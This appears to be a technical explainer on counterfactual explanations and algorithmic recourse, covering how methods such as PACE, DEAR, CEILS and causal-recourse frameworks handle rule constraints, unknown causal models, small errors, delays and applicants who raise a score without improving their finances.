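With 100 labels, nearly 80% of the answers respected the rule that age can't fall. But the labels came from a program that applied the rule, and real users would be less consistent. A yes-or-no label also leaves out the reason. Someone who rejects a master's degree at 41 may think it takes longer, be unable to afford it or not want one, but the network only learns to avoid similar rows.

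### When a rule is only a penalty

A search that penalises breaking a rule can still break it if the other terms improve enough to outweigh the penalty. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (Afrabandpey and Spranger, 2022) describes a stricter method, in which an expert supplies rules on one or two features and the search rejects any step that would break them. The person receiving the explanation can add their own constraints.

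In *FCx* (September 2026), Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos returned to penalties, using many more than before. Their method also uses a variational autoencoder.

1. It removes immutable features such as race from the part of the row that the network can change, and copies the original values back afterwards. This deals with the man who turned white.
2. It penalises violations of hard rules from experts, including the rules on age and education.
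3. It derives soft rules from the data.
4. It adds penalties for changing many features and for landing far from other counterfactuals.

For the soft rules, Markou and colleagues use the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. It starts by linking every pair of features. It deletes a link if the two features turn out to be statistically independent once it accounts for others, and then works out the direction of the remaining links where the data allow. (Getting from such a graph to a full causal model with equations is a harder problem.) The network then minimises

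$$\lambda_{1}\sum_{\text{unlinked pairs}}\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)^2\;+\;\lambda_{2}\sum_{\text{linked pairs}}\max\bigl(0,\;\theta-\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)\bigr)^2$$

The covariance measures how much two features rise and fall together. The first sum discourages unlinked features from varying together, and the second requires linked features to vary together by at least $\theta$.

This discards much of what the PC algorithm found. Covariance is the same in both directions, so the penalty can't distinguish salary raising savings from savings raising salary. It can also penalise covariances that are consistent with a correct graph. If salary affects savings and savings affect investment income, then salary and investment income should vary together, but the first sum discourages this because they have no direct link. If one feature lowers another, their covariance is negative, which the second sum penalises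 whenever $\theta$ is positive.

On the Adult data, all of the FCx counterfactuals changed the prediction, and 82.92% satisfied the rule linking age and education, compared with 70.38% for the 2019 method. On Folktables, a newer census dataset, 84.32% satisfied the rule for FCx and 67.95% for the 2019 method.

Markou and colleagues say their method guarantees feasibility, but about one in six of its answers for the Adult data breaks a rule in its training objective. A lender could check each answer and discard those that break a rule, but some people would then get no answer.

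They also retrained the network without the soft rules. The share of answers that followed the experts' rule fell by only two or three percentage points on three of the datasets, and by 13 on Folktables. So the soft rules helped the network follow a rule it already had. Because the score counts only that rule, we can't use it to judge whether the soft rules captured any real causal relationships.

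### Allowing only legal moves

A penalty can fail to prevent illegal changes, so another option is to exclude them from the search. Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (July 2026) did this in *PACE* with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver lists every combination that satisfies a set of rules.

Five features describe each person in the Adult data. Age and sex are fixed. Education can move one level up or down, occupation can change only by moves on a permitted list, and weekly hours can change by 5 or 10. PACE first lists all the legal ways to change one feature and runs the model on each result. If none changes the prediction, it tries changing two features at once, and so on up to a limit.

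Iakovets and colleagues compared it with five other methods on 1,000 people. They used the official version of DiCE, a popular program that generates several different counterfactuals. They wrote their own simplified versions of the three methods marked "style" in the table.

| Method | Changed the prediction | Kept the rules |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% |
| VCNet-style | 32.5% | 45.2% |
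| C-CHVAE-style | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% |
| Wachter-style | 13.1% | 0.8% |

Four of the five rivals found a valid counterfactual more often than PACE, but most of their answers broke the rules. PACE's 100% compliance follows automatically from its design, as Iakovets and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of people who receive a valid answer that follows the rules. This share is 24% for PACE and about 15% for the next best method.

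The logic solver contributed little to PACE's success rate. In a second test on 200 people, a random search restricted to legal changes succeeded as often as PACE, 29.5% of the time. A random search that proposed any change and then discarded the illegal ones succeeded 22% of the time, because only about one proposal in nine was legal. An exhaustive search matters more when there are many legal options. It can also establish that no legal change works.

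For about three quarters of the people in the main test, no permitted change was enough, but that share depends heavily on the rules. Iakovets and colleagues loosened them in stages, letting people move further along the ladders of education and occupation. The average number of permitted options rose from 57 to 925, and the share of people with a valid one rose from 24% to 83%. The model was the same throughout, and whoever wrote the rules decided how far a person could realistically move.

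The rules fix age but let education go up by a level, so PACE can recommend that a 41-year-old with a bachelor's degree have a master's degree at 41, and it would score this as fully plausible. Because age is fixed, it can't recommend the sensible version, a master's degree at 44. The rules also let someone with a master's degree go back to a bachelor's, which the 2019 rule forbade.

This kind of plausibility score measures whether an answer follows the rules as written. Iakovets and colleagues also compared the answers with real records. PACE's answers were much closer to them than those of an unrestricted search, with an average distance to the five nearest records of 0.354 against 0.944. But a 41-year-old with a master's degree is also close to real records, which is how the problem arose. Neither the score nor the distance replaces asking people what they find believable.

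### Learning which features move together

Writing rules by hand takes effort, and people forget some. *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022) introduces DEAR, a method that learns from the data how features vary together. It is meant as a compromise between assuming that features are independent and requiring a causal model.

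An autoencoder splits each person's row into one feature that the person will act on, $x_S$, and a code $v$ that summarises everything else. Its second half, the decoder $g$, rebuilds the whole row from the two. A penalty during training discourages $v$ from carrying information that belongs to $x_S$. To find a counterfactual, DEAR keeps $v$ fixed and changes the chosen feature by $d$:

$$x'=g(v,\;x_S+d)$$

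The decoder fills in the other features. This resembles the three steps for a structural counterfactual, with $v$ in place of the background variables. Pawelczyk and colleagues can therefore divide a recommendation into a direct change, $d$, and the indirect changes that come with it. Unlike a causal search, their method counts both as effort.

On three datasets, with two predictive models each, DEAR always found a change that reversed the prediction. In one of the Adult tests, a method that searched only among the compressed codes found such a change for 35% of people. DEAR's changes were also typically smaller than those found by such methods, by up to about half.

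In one worked example from the Adult data, the rival method raised a 45-year-old woman's education score from 9 to 11 but left her age at 45, again adding education without adding the years it takes. DEAR left her education alone and cut her capital loss, the money she had lost on investments, from 60 to 41. As indirect effects, her working week went from 0 to 24 hours and she entered a specialised occupation. These features may well vary together in the data, but a smaller investment loss doesn't cause someone to get a job.

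Pawelczyk and colleagues warn against mistaking the output for causal recourse. The danger is greatest when the person changes an effect and the data imply that its cause will change too. Suppose that, among a bank's applicants, each extra dollar of savings goes with an extra dollar of salary. A decoder trained on them would predict that a deposit raises the depositor's salary. It would count six points per dollar deposited, five for the balance and one for the salary, and recommend a deposit of about \$4,170 to the applicant who is 25,000 points short. But the salary wouldn't change, so the applicant would end up about 4,200 points short of approval. The independent-features assumption gives the right answer here, \$5,000, so learning from correlation can be worse than ignoring it.

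*Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (February 2026) looks more causal because its method uses a graph with arrows. It opens with the same problem of education rising without age. Its classifier gives each feature a normal distribution whose average is a weighted sum of the features with arrows into it. The weights differ between the two classes, and the classifier picks the class under which the whole profile is more likely. The NOTEARS algorithm finds the arrows from data by searching for a sparse graph without loops.

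The distance also takes account of how features vary together. For two features in standard units with correlation $\rho$, its classical form gives changes of $a$ and $b$ a distance of

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{a^2-2\rho ab+b^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If salary and savings have a correlation of 0.8, raising salary by 1 with savings unchanged counts as a distance of 1.67. Raising salary by 1 and savings by 0.8 counts as a distance of only 1. The smaller distance makes sense when a raise leads to more savings. But raising savings by 1 and salary by 0.8 also counts as a distance of 1, even though saving more doesn't bring a raise.

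The arrows don't correct this. According to the paper, they encode dependence between features and do not describe the effects of interventions. With only two features of this kind, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well.

The method adds protection against small misses, so someone who nearly follows the advice should still succeed. It looks for a counterfactual, then for the small deviation most likely to undo it, and repeats until no such deviation does more than negligible damage. Accounting for dependence between features made one version very slow. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, an average run took about 2 seconds when the features had no arrows between them and 872 seconds with 18 arrows. A version that solves the original equations directly took less than a tenth of a second, but it doesn't give the same assurance of finding the best answer. The tests covered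 banknotes, diabetes and radar signals. The method accepts only continuous features, so it couldn't use the census categories for education without further work.

### Limits that differ from person to person

Unlike rules about age, some limits apply only to particular people. Mahajan and colleagues mention a user who can't move to another city because of their family. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, from April 2026, measured what happens when a search respects such limits. It used a synthetic loan dataset with a known causal model, in which people can in principle act on four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. It then ruled out some of these at random for each applicant.

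The paper uses two searches. The exact search uses the true equations and accepts only plausible profiles, here meaning those at least as likely as the person's current one. The learned search uses a neural network and favours plausible profiles but does not require them.

| Features a person can act on | Exact search: valid | Learned search: valid | Learned search: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
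| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With fewer features, the exact search more often finds nothing. The learned search still reverses the decision for most people, but the profiles it produces get stranger. The average cost of the successful recommendations hardly changes, so a bank that looked only at cost would miss the problem.

Adding constraints lowers the validity score. But the exact search uses the right equations, so when it fails, the applicant has no plausible way to get the loan through the features they can change, at least at the resolution of the search. Dropping the constraints would raise the score without helping that applicant. This is also true of PACE, to the extent that its rules are right.

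Preferences caused fewer problems when simulated applicants ranked the four features by difficulty instead of ruling any out. The exact search succeeded as often as before. The learned search recommended changing a person's least favourite feature in only 3% to 4% of cases, down from 85%, but the plausibility of its profiles fell from 88.6% to between 53% and 63%. The exact search still recommended changing the least favourite feature for at least 39% of people, which is a problem for anyone who ranked a feature last because they couldn't change it at all.

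The preferences in these tests were drawn at random, but real preferences would depend on people's circumstances. In a further simulation, the researchers made the features a person could change depend on income. Women in the dataset already needed more effort than men to change their outcomes, and the gap widened in this simulation.

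## A student resits an exam: advice under an unknown causal model

Most of the causal methods so far need correct equations linking a person's features, and in practice someone has to estimate these from data. The main example in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, from May 2026, shows how much can stay unknown even then. A student skips the teaching assistants' office hours and fails an exam. The university encourages them to attend office hours and resit two weeks later. Their score depends on office hours, but also on ability, stress and sleep, which nobody records. At the resit they will have the same ability but may be calmer or more tired.

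Data on other students may not show how office hours would affect this student. Even if they did, the student will have changed between failing the exam and resitting it.

### Two models that fit the same data

Let $X$ be 1 for students who attend office hours and 0 for the rest, and let $W$ be the score, with a pass mark of 1. Plečko and colleagues give two abstract models that we can read as rival accounts of the exam:

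$$\text{Model A:}\quad W:=X+U$$

$$\text{Model B:}\quad W:=U\ \text{ if } X=0,\qquad W:=1-U\ \text{ if } X=1$$

The background variable $U$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In model A, office hours add one point to everyone's score. In model B, they add $1-2U$ points, so they help students who do badly on their own and harm those who do very well, perhaps because the strongest students would have used the time better alone.

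A student skipped office hours and scored 0.5, so $U=0.5$. If they attend, they score 1.5 and pass under model A, but score 0.5 again and fail under model B.

No survey of students can distinguish the two models. In both, scores are normally distributed with the same spread, around 0 for students who stay away from office hours and around 1 for those who attend, because $U$ and $-U$ have the same distribution. A randomised trial couldn't distinguish them either, because both models predict that office hours raise scores by one point on average. To distinguish them, the university would have to observe the same student, with the same $U$, both with and without office hours.

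In 2020, Karimi, von Kügelgen, Schölkopf and Valera used a similar pair of models to prove that if an action affects other features, recourse cannot in general be guaranteed without the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. The \$5,000 deposit in the savings example affects no other feature, so this result does not apply to it. Even the true equations may not be enough to guarantee recourse, because one person's record can fit several values of the background variables.

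Researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming that the background variable is added to the rest of the equation, as in the savings example. Under that assumption, model A is possible and model B isn't. The assumption may well be reasonable for office hours, but the data can't confirm it.

### The average applicant and this one

A trial can measure an average effect correctly and still mislead an individual. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* has an example with four yes-or-no features and a rule that approves anyone with at least three of them. For a college applicant, the features could be a preparatory course, a certificate from that course, work experience and a reference. Half of those who take the course earn the certificate. Half of all applicants have work experience. Everyone with work experience has a reference, and so do half of the others.

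One applicant has none of the four, and the college advises them to take the course and get a reference. If every applicant did this, they would all have those two, and three quarters would get in. Only those with neither work experience nor a certificate would be rejected. But this applicant has no work experience, so their admission depends on the certificate, and their chance is one half.

Plečko and colleagues instead contrast the one half with zero, which they get by considering only people who take the course and still have no certificate. This effectively assumes that the course can't lead to a certificate, which is the independent-features assumption again. The gap between three quarters and one half is smaller, but it more fairly illustrates why a trial result isn't a personal forecast.

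### Averaging over equations or over people

Karimi and three co-authors propose two ways to give advice without knowing the true equations. Both require a known causal graph and no hidden common causes.

One way is to keep the advice individual but treat the equations as uncertain. It assumes that the background variables are additive and normally distributed. For the rest of each equation it uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that favours those consistent with the data. The method averages over these curves, so an action leads to a range of possible profiles instead of a single one. It then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

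$$\mathbb{E}[h]-\gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[h]}\;\ge\;0.5$$

Here $h$ is the lender's score for the resulting profile, and 0.5 is the score needed for approval. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the level of caution. When $\gamma$ is zero, the expected score only has to reach 0.5. A larger $\gamma$ requires a margin above 0.5 that grows with the uncertainty about the score.

The other way makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It holds the features that the action cannot affect at the person's own values, and averages the action's effect over people who share those values. For the college applicant, these are people without work experience, and the method correctly gives one half.

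The method is less useful to the student who scored 0.5. Because office hours affect the score, the method ignores the score and treats all the students in the course as the "similar people". Half of them would pass with office hours, so the estimated chance of passing is one half whether model A or model B is true. This doesn't overstate what is known, but the student could have learned as much from the pass rate.

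The four tested both methods on simulated loan applicants, for whom they knew the true causal equations. The applicants had seven features: age, gender, education, income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The table gives the results for a lender using logistic regression. Cost is the size of the change, as a percentage of each feature's range.

| Equations used | Advice that worked | Average cost |
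|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One fitted straight line per feature | 19% | 15.4 |
| One fitted curve per feature | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible curves | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The two methods with a single fitted equation recommended actions that took nearly the same effort as the best ones, so they were probably close to right. But the action that takes the least effort brings an applicant exactly to the approval boundary, where a small error is enough to cause a refusal. The advice based on many curves worked every time and took 14% more effort than the true minimum. Averaging over similar people took 50% more effort.

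The 19% is the worst case in these tests. When the lending model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, single fitted equations worked for 92% to 94% of applicants. The ranking of the methods also depends on whether the assumptions hold. In a smaller test where the background variables were not additive, the average over similar people worked every time, the average over curves worked 95% of the time, and a single fitted curve worked 70% of the time.

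### Learned models and the cost of searching

A bank that already uses a counterfactual search may not want to replace it. *Counterfactual Explanations as Interventions in Latent Space* (Crupi, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2021) describes CEILS, a method that adds causal knowledge to an existing search. Three of the four researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. CEILS starts from a causal graph and has three steps.

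1. Train a regression model to predict each feature from its direct causes. Whatever the prediction misses counts as the person's background variable.
2. Run the ordinary search on the background variables instead of the features. The lender's model still judges the features, so the method converts each candidate back before scoring it.
3. Convert the final answer back into features.

In the savings example, a search of this kind could raise the salary while keeping the \$2,500 surplus fixed, and the balance would change accordingly. Changes to a background variable act like additive interventions.

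Crupi and colleagues point out that running the ordinary search first and working out the actions afterwards, though simpler, might recommend a profile that requires holding down a feature the person can only increase.

CEILS assumes a correct graph, additive background variables and no hidden common causes. It also relies on one fitted equation per feature, so it can make the kind of error that cut the success rate to 19% in the 2020 test.

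*CARMA* (Majumdar and Valera, 2024) uses a causal normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to convert features into background variables and back. This model is more flexible, since the background variables no longer have to be additive. It still needs a graph without loops, no hidden common causes, and smooth equations in which each value of a feature corresponds to exactly one value of its background variable. But the conversions the network learns are always increasing, so it would predict that a student who does well alone would also do well with help. It would therefore favor model A over model B without any additional evidence for A.

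CARMA is mainly designed for speed. A causal search has to choose which features to change and how far to change them, and it repeats this for every applicant. With 20 features open to action, there are more than a million possible sets of features to change. Karimi and the co-authors suggest allowing only about three changes at once, which would leave 1,350 sets. CARMA trains two networks in advance, one to pick the features and one to pick the amounts. Training requires no examples of ideal advice, and the trained networks can produce advice for a new applicant immediately. In tests, the recommendations came close to those of a search that used the true equations. But the lender's model has to be differentiable, which excludes random forests.

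A network that answers quickly isn't guaranteed to find the action that requires the least effort, and there may be no quick way to find it. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) reviewed the proven results on this problem in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. For most kinds of predictive model, though not decision trees, finding the counterfactual that requires the least effort is NP-hard. There is no known method for solving NP-hard problems whose running time stays manageable as they grow, and most experts believe none exists. The three also proved that in some settings it is hard even to find a counterfactual that requires effort within a fixed factor of the minimum.

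All these results concern searches without a causal model. A search that treats the features as independent is a causal search on a graph with no arrows between them, so in the worst case a general causal search can't be easier than a search without one.

### The second attempt

So far, the student's background variables have stayed the same. In the full exam model, Plečko and colleagues drop that assumption:

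$$T:=X+2U_1-U_2+U_3,\qquad\text{pass if }T\ge 1$$

$T$ is the score and, as before, $X$ is office hours. $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ are ability, stress and sleep, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

A student who skipped office hours scores 0. A structural counterfactual keeps all three background variables fixed, so the student would score exactly 1 and pass with office hours, but would score 0 on every resit without them. In reality, a student's score can vary between sittings even with the same preparation.

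The 2026 framework therefore splits a person's background into a part that stays fixed and a part that depends on circumstances and is drawn again. At the resit, the student's ability is unchanged, but their stress and sleep are new draws from the same distributions.

Suppose first that we know the student's background: ability 1, stress 1 and sleep −1. They are an able student who was tense and tired, and their score was 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If they attend office hours, their new score is

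$$T^{*}=1+2\cdot 1-U_2^{*}+U_3^{*}\sim N(3,\,2)$$

$$P(T^{*}\ge 1)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{3-1}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx 0.92$$

where the asterisks mark values at the resit and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper prints 0.76 because it drops the coefficient of 2 in front of ability at this step. By coincidence, 0.76 is this student's chance of passing the resit without office hours.

But the university doesn't know the student's ability, only that they didn't attend office hours and scored 0. A student with an ability of −1 who was calm and well rested could have got the same score, and would have only an 8% chance of passing the resit even with office hours.

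To average over everyone with this record, let $S=2U_1-U_2+U_3$ be the combined background at the first attempt and $S^{*}$ at the second. Each has a variance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. They share only the ability term, so their covariance is 4. The standard formulas for two normal variables then give

$$S^{*}\mid S=0\;\sim\;N\!\left(\tfrac46\cdot 0,\;\;6-\tfrac{4^2}{6}\right)=N\!\left(0,\tfrac{10}{3}\right)$$

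With office hours, $T^{*}=1+S^{*}$. This is as likely to be above 1 as below it, so the chance of passing is one half. The same equations cover other versions of the resit:

| Student who scored 0 without office hours | Chance of passing the resit |
|---|---|
| Attends, same stress and sleep as before | 100% |
| Attends, new draws of stress and sleep | 50% |
| Stays away, new draws of stress and sleep | 29% |
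| Attends, but with more stress and less sleep on average | 14% |

Attending office hours turns a certain fail into a certain pass if the background variables stay fixed, but raises the chance of passing from 29% to 50% if they are drawn again. The advice is still good in the second case, but the university shouldn't promise a pass. Plečko and colleagues therefore look for the least demanding action that reaches a chosen probability of success. If the university chose 80%, office hours alone wouldn't be enough for this student.

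Karimi and co-authors had already pointed out that background variables should stay fixed if they describe the person, but that it makes more sense to average over them if they describe surroundings that change between two loan applications. The 2026 framework allows both within a single feature.

### When past students are a guide to the resit

In the last row of the table, students are more anxious before a resit and sleep worse, so average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1. The university couldn't learn this from first attempts. To use such data, it needs a condition that Plečko and colleagues call post-recourse stability, which has two parts:

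- Features that are not downstream of the action keep exactly the same background variables.
- For downstream features, the fixed part of the background stays the same, and the rest comes from the same distribution as before.

If the condition holds, then among people with the same direct causes, a feature has the same distribution after the action as before. For example, if every student attended office hours, their scores would follow $N(1,6)$ at both the first attempt and the resit. With the extra stress and lost sleep, resit scores would instead follow $N(-1,6)$, and predictions based on past records would be too high.

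The condition is hard to meet. Plečko and colleagues say it fails when people do better on repeated tries of a standardised test, and a resit is a lot like that. The student has already seen the exam once, which probably helps whether or not they go to office hours. The first part of the condition is also doubtful for loans, because an applicant who spends a year raising their income is very unlikely to keep everything else in their life the same.

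### Linking the first score to the second

The 50% came from knowing that ability accounts for two thirds of the variance in the students' background. Real data don't include that fraction, so the framework replaces it with an assumption about ranks.

The student who scored 0 is exactly in the middle of those who skipped office hours. At the resit they will have some rank among those who attended. A copula models how the two ranks are linked. Plečko and colleagues use Frank's copula and set its strength with a number $\tau$. At $\tau=1$ people keep their rank, at $\tau=0$ the two ranks are unrelated, and below zero high ranks tend to become low ones. Model A is the extreme where the student keeps their rank, and model B is the extreme where the order reverses.

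To predict the effect of an action, the method goes through the downstream features in causal order.

1. From ordinary data, learn how each feature is distributed for given values of its direct causes.
2. Find the person's rank in that distribution.
3. Draw many new ranks from the copula.
4. Convert each new rank into a value, using the causes as they are after the action.

The lender's model then judges each simulated profile, and the share it approves is the estimated chance of success.

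A student who scored 0 without office hours would have an even chance of passing with them unless the first rank completely determines the second ($\tau=1$), because someone in the middle is equally likely to move up or down. At $\tau=1$ they stay exactly in the middle, score 1 with office hours and pass. A student who scored −1 without office hours would score 0 with them at $\tau=1$ and be certain to fail, but would have an even chance of passing at $\tau=0$. In the exam model itself, this second student's chance of passing is about 36%.

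Surveys and ordinary trials record each person only once, so they can't be used to estimate $\tau$. An analyst can try several values and see how much the advice changes. Estimating $\tau$ requires recording the same people before and after they act. Such records come closest to separating models A and B, because if hardly anything in the background changed between the two attempts, they would practically show the same student with and without office hours.

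Such records are biased because only people who were refused or failed try again. Students who fail tend to have been unusually stressed or tired, so they would improve on average without any help. In the exam model, a student who skipped office hours and scored −2 can expect about −1.3 at a resit even if they skip them again. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that gain would look like an effect of office hours. Plečko and colleagues avoid this by estimating $\tau$ from the second rank given the first.

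They also assume that recorded features explain who follows the advice. If the students who follow it are more determined, and nobody records determination, the estimate is still wrong.

Frank's copula may not fit. The exam model, for example, has normal variables, which imply a different copula. The framework includes a test of fit, and a third method for cases where the copula fails it or stability doesn't hold. This method learns a feature's later value directly from the person's earlier value and from the feature's causes before and after the action. For linear models with normal variables, Plečko and colleagues proved that using the first attempt multiplies the unavoidable squared error by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the old and new background. In the exam, $\rho$ is two thirds, so the error falls from 6 to 10/3, as calculated above.

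They tried the methods on records of 10,459 applicants for home equity loans. One part of the test covered refused applicants with a poor payment record who used more than half of their credit limit. The simulated action cut that use to 20% and raised the share of accounts with no late payments to 85%. As expected, the predicted outcomes varied more when $\tau$ was lower.

The records contain no second applications, so for the other tests the researchers simulated them. In one version, the ranks followed Frank's copula, and the test rejected the copula about as rarely as it should. In the other, everyone moved up in rank by a random amount, and the test usually rejected the copula. In that version, the direct method gave the most accurate predictions for 50 test applicants, followed by a method that ignored their earlier values, with the copula method last. This is decent evidence that the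 statistics work when the simulated data fit the methods' assumptions. We don't know which version real applicants resemble more, and a lender could find out only by following them over time.

### Wrong graphs and hidden common causes

All these methods take the causal graph as given. Crupi and colleagues mention programs that propose a graph from data, but recommend that experts check the result.

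If an analyst leaves out an arrow, such as the one from income to spending, the method again assumes that those features are independent. An unnecessary arrow does less harm, because the method will estimate an effect close to zero if the causal order is right and there are enough data. For the home equity data, Plečko and colleagues put ten features into five groups and let every group affect all the later ones, so their graph depends mainly on the order of the groups.

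Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. Suppose office hours do nothing, and students who attend score a point higher only because motivated students both attend and study more. The exam data would look the same as before. The university would still estimate that the student who scored 0 has a 50% chance with office hours, when the true figure is 29% whether they attend or not. A trial would at least help here, because assigning places at random breaks the link between motivation and attendance.

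When there is no trial, Karimi and colleagues suggest recommending only actions whose effects can still be determined from the data, or calculating a range of possible effects. Some applicants would then get vaguer advice or none. The goodness-of-fit test for the copula can also detect a wrong graph or a hidden cause, but a rejection doesn't show which assumption failed.

### Small errors

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) proved in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that, even with the right causal model, the least demanding advice can fail because of an arbitrarily small error in a person's data. They make the common assumptions that larger changes take more effort, that anyone who can make a change can also make a smaller one, and that the background variables are additive.

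The smallest action that gets an applicant approved would fail for someone very similar to them. The proof is that if it worked for everyone very similar, it would work for someone slightly further from approval. The applicant could then do slightly less and still succeed, so the action wouldn't have been the smallest.

The raise to \$85,000 in the savings example brings the applicant to exactly 225,000 points. If their balance is one dollar lower than expected, they have 224,995 points and the lender refuses.

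Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this on five datasets by searching for the smallest error that would undo each recommendation. Errors between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough. In the Adult census data, where the standard deviation of age is 13.6 years, that range runs from about 50 days down to about seven minutes. These are worst cases, since the search looks for the most damaging error, and a random one would often do no harm. But an applicant who lands on the boundary has no margin for error.

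The remedy is to add a safety margin to the advice. For linear models, advice that still works despite errors up to a given size is the same as ordinary advice for meeting a higher lending threshold. If the applicant's starting salary might be \$1,000 lower than recorded, they should aim for a raise of \$11,000 instead of \$10,000. With other models, there may be no action that works despite such errors, even when one would work without them.

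That margin requires more effort from the applicant. The lender could instead honour its promise when someone just misses, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that this may leave a person with a loan they can't repay. They would rather change the lender's model to rely more on features people can change and to respond to small changes in a roughly linear way. In their tests, this let more people find safe advice. Accuracy fell by at most 3%, and it didn't fall at all on three of the five datasets.

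### Long delays

The student resits after two weeks, but paying off debts can take months and a degree takes years. In a credit-scoring experiment reported in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Beretta and Cinquini (2023) found that a causal model without response times could recommend actions that looked optimal but took too long to be practical.

The applicant's circumstances also change in the meantime. Suppose rising rents reduce the balance in the savings example by \$500 a year, and the raise takes four years. When the salary reaches \$85,000, the balance is \$26,000 instead of \$28,000. The total is 215,000 points, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant would have needed a raise of \$14,000 to be approved.

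De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, worked out when advice still works after a delay. Advice based on similar people stays optimal if the population as a whole isn't changing. If there is a trend, such as inflation, the action a person needs can change with the date. Individual advice is less reliable because it depends on future values of the background variables. They proved that it can't be optimal unless those variables have no randomness left. In the exam example, one such variable is how well the student will sleep in two weeks, which nobody can know today.

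A safety margin buys some time. But for any fixed margin, there is a trend and a delay that will use it up. In simulations, De Toni and colleagues gave causal and non-causal methods a margin and the causal ones the true equations. By the fiftieth time step, their advice failed more often the stronger the trend was. (The lending model stayed the same throughout. Retraining it would be a further source of failure.)

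The applicant also can't just ask for new advice when the old advice fails. If the first recommendation was to get a degree and the next is to increase their income by 10%, that takes time too, and the requirements may have changed again by the time they achieve it.

De Toni and colleagues instead propose simulating what the person's features might be when the action takes effect, and looking for an action that would work across those simulated futures. In their simulations, this method held up better against trends. But it needs a forecast of how the person's features will change, so a lender that doesn't know the causal equations today would also have to predict their effects over several years.

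## Opening dummy credit accounts: a better score without better finances

The methods described so far all aim to change the decision of the lender's model. Even those that use detailed knowledge of how an applicant's features affect one another don't account for whether the applicant becomes more likely to repay the loan. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score. A causal model of the features may correctly predict every effect on the score, even though the accounts don't improve the applicant's finances.

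Acceptance means getting a better decision from the model, and improvement means a better actual situation, such as a greater ability to repay. Getting acceptance without improvement is called gaming.

A model can give a higher score for extra cards because it learns whatever predicts repayment, including things that don't cause it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, use car insurance as their example. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, and nobody records how defensively people drive, so a model learns to predict lower risk for minivan owners. A reckless driver who buys a minivan lowers their predicted risk but still drives recklessly. The number of credit cards could work the same way if people who manage money well tend to have more of them.

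### The applicant's best response

In the 2026 model, the lender gives each applicant a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of their features. An action $a$ changes the features by $G_x^\top a$ and the true outcome by $G_y^\top a$. The matrix $G_x$ adds up the effects along every path in the causal graph, so it includes indirect effects. The recommended action gives the applicant the best trade-off between score and effort:

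$$\max_a\; w^\top(x+G_x^\top a)-\frac1\kappa\,a^\top C a\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad a^*=\frac{\kappa}{2}\,C^{-1}G_x w$$

The matrix $C$ specifies how difficult the actions are, and a larger $\kappa$ makes all of them easier. The solution contains $G_x$ but not $G_y$, so the advice depends on the causal relations among the features but not on what causes the outcome.

Suppose two features, savings and number of cards, don't affect each other and each has a weight of 1 in the score. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $\kappa=2$, the applicant's best response is to save one unit more and open one more card, which raises the score by 2. If only savings affect the ability to repay, the true outcome rises by 1, so half of the increase in the score comes from gaming. An applicant who only opened the card would raise their score by 1 without becoming more able to repay.

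### Cough drops and vaccines

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, make improvement the goal of the search. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to decide which visitors without a test certificate are probably free of Covid. In their invented data, half the visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, while 91% of the unvaccinated are infected. Symptoms match infection 95% of the time. (The figures aren't realistic, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

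The fitted model admits everyone without symptoms and rejects everyone else. Suppressing symptoms with cough drops has a cost of 0.1 and vaccination has a cost of 0.5, so a search for the lowest-cost way to be admitted recommends cough drops. Everyone who takes them is admitted, but the drops don't reduce infection. The model's predictions were correct for roughly 95% of these people before they took the drops and about 5% afterwards.

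ICR replaces the condition that the model must approve:

$$\min_a\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(Y^{*}=1\mid do(a),\,\text{what we know about the person})\ge\gamma$$

Here $Y^{*}=1$ means a good outcome after the action, and $\gamma$ is the minimum chance of improvement the advice must give. Cough drops don't affect infection, so the search never recommends them.

The method has an individual and a group version. The individual version needs a full structural causal model, including an equation for the outcome, and uses everything known about the person. For example, an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is 99.5% likely to be infected. According to the equations, an infected visitor like this would have been healthy if vaccinated, so the chance of improvement is also 99.5%.

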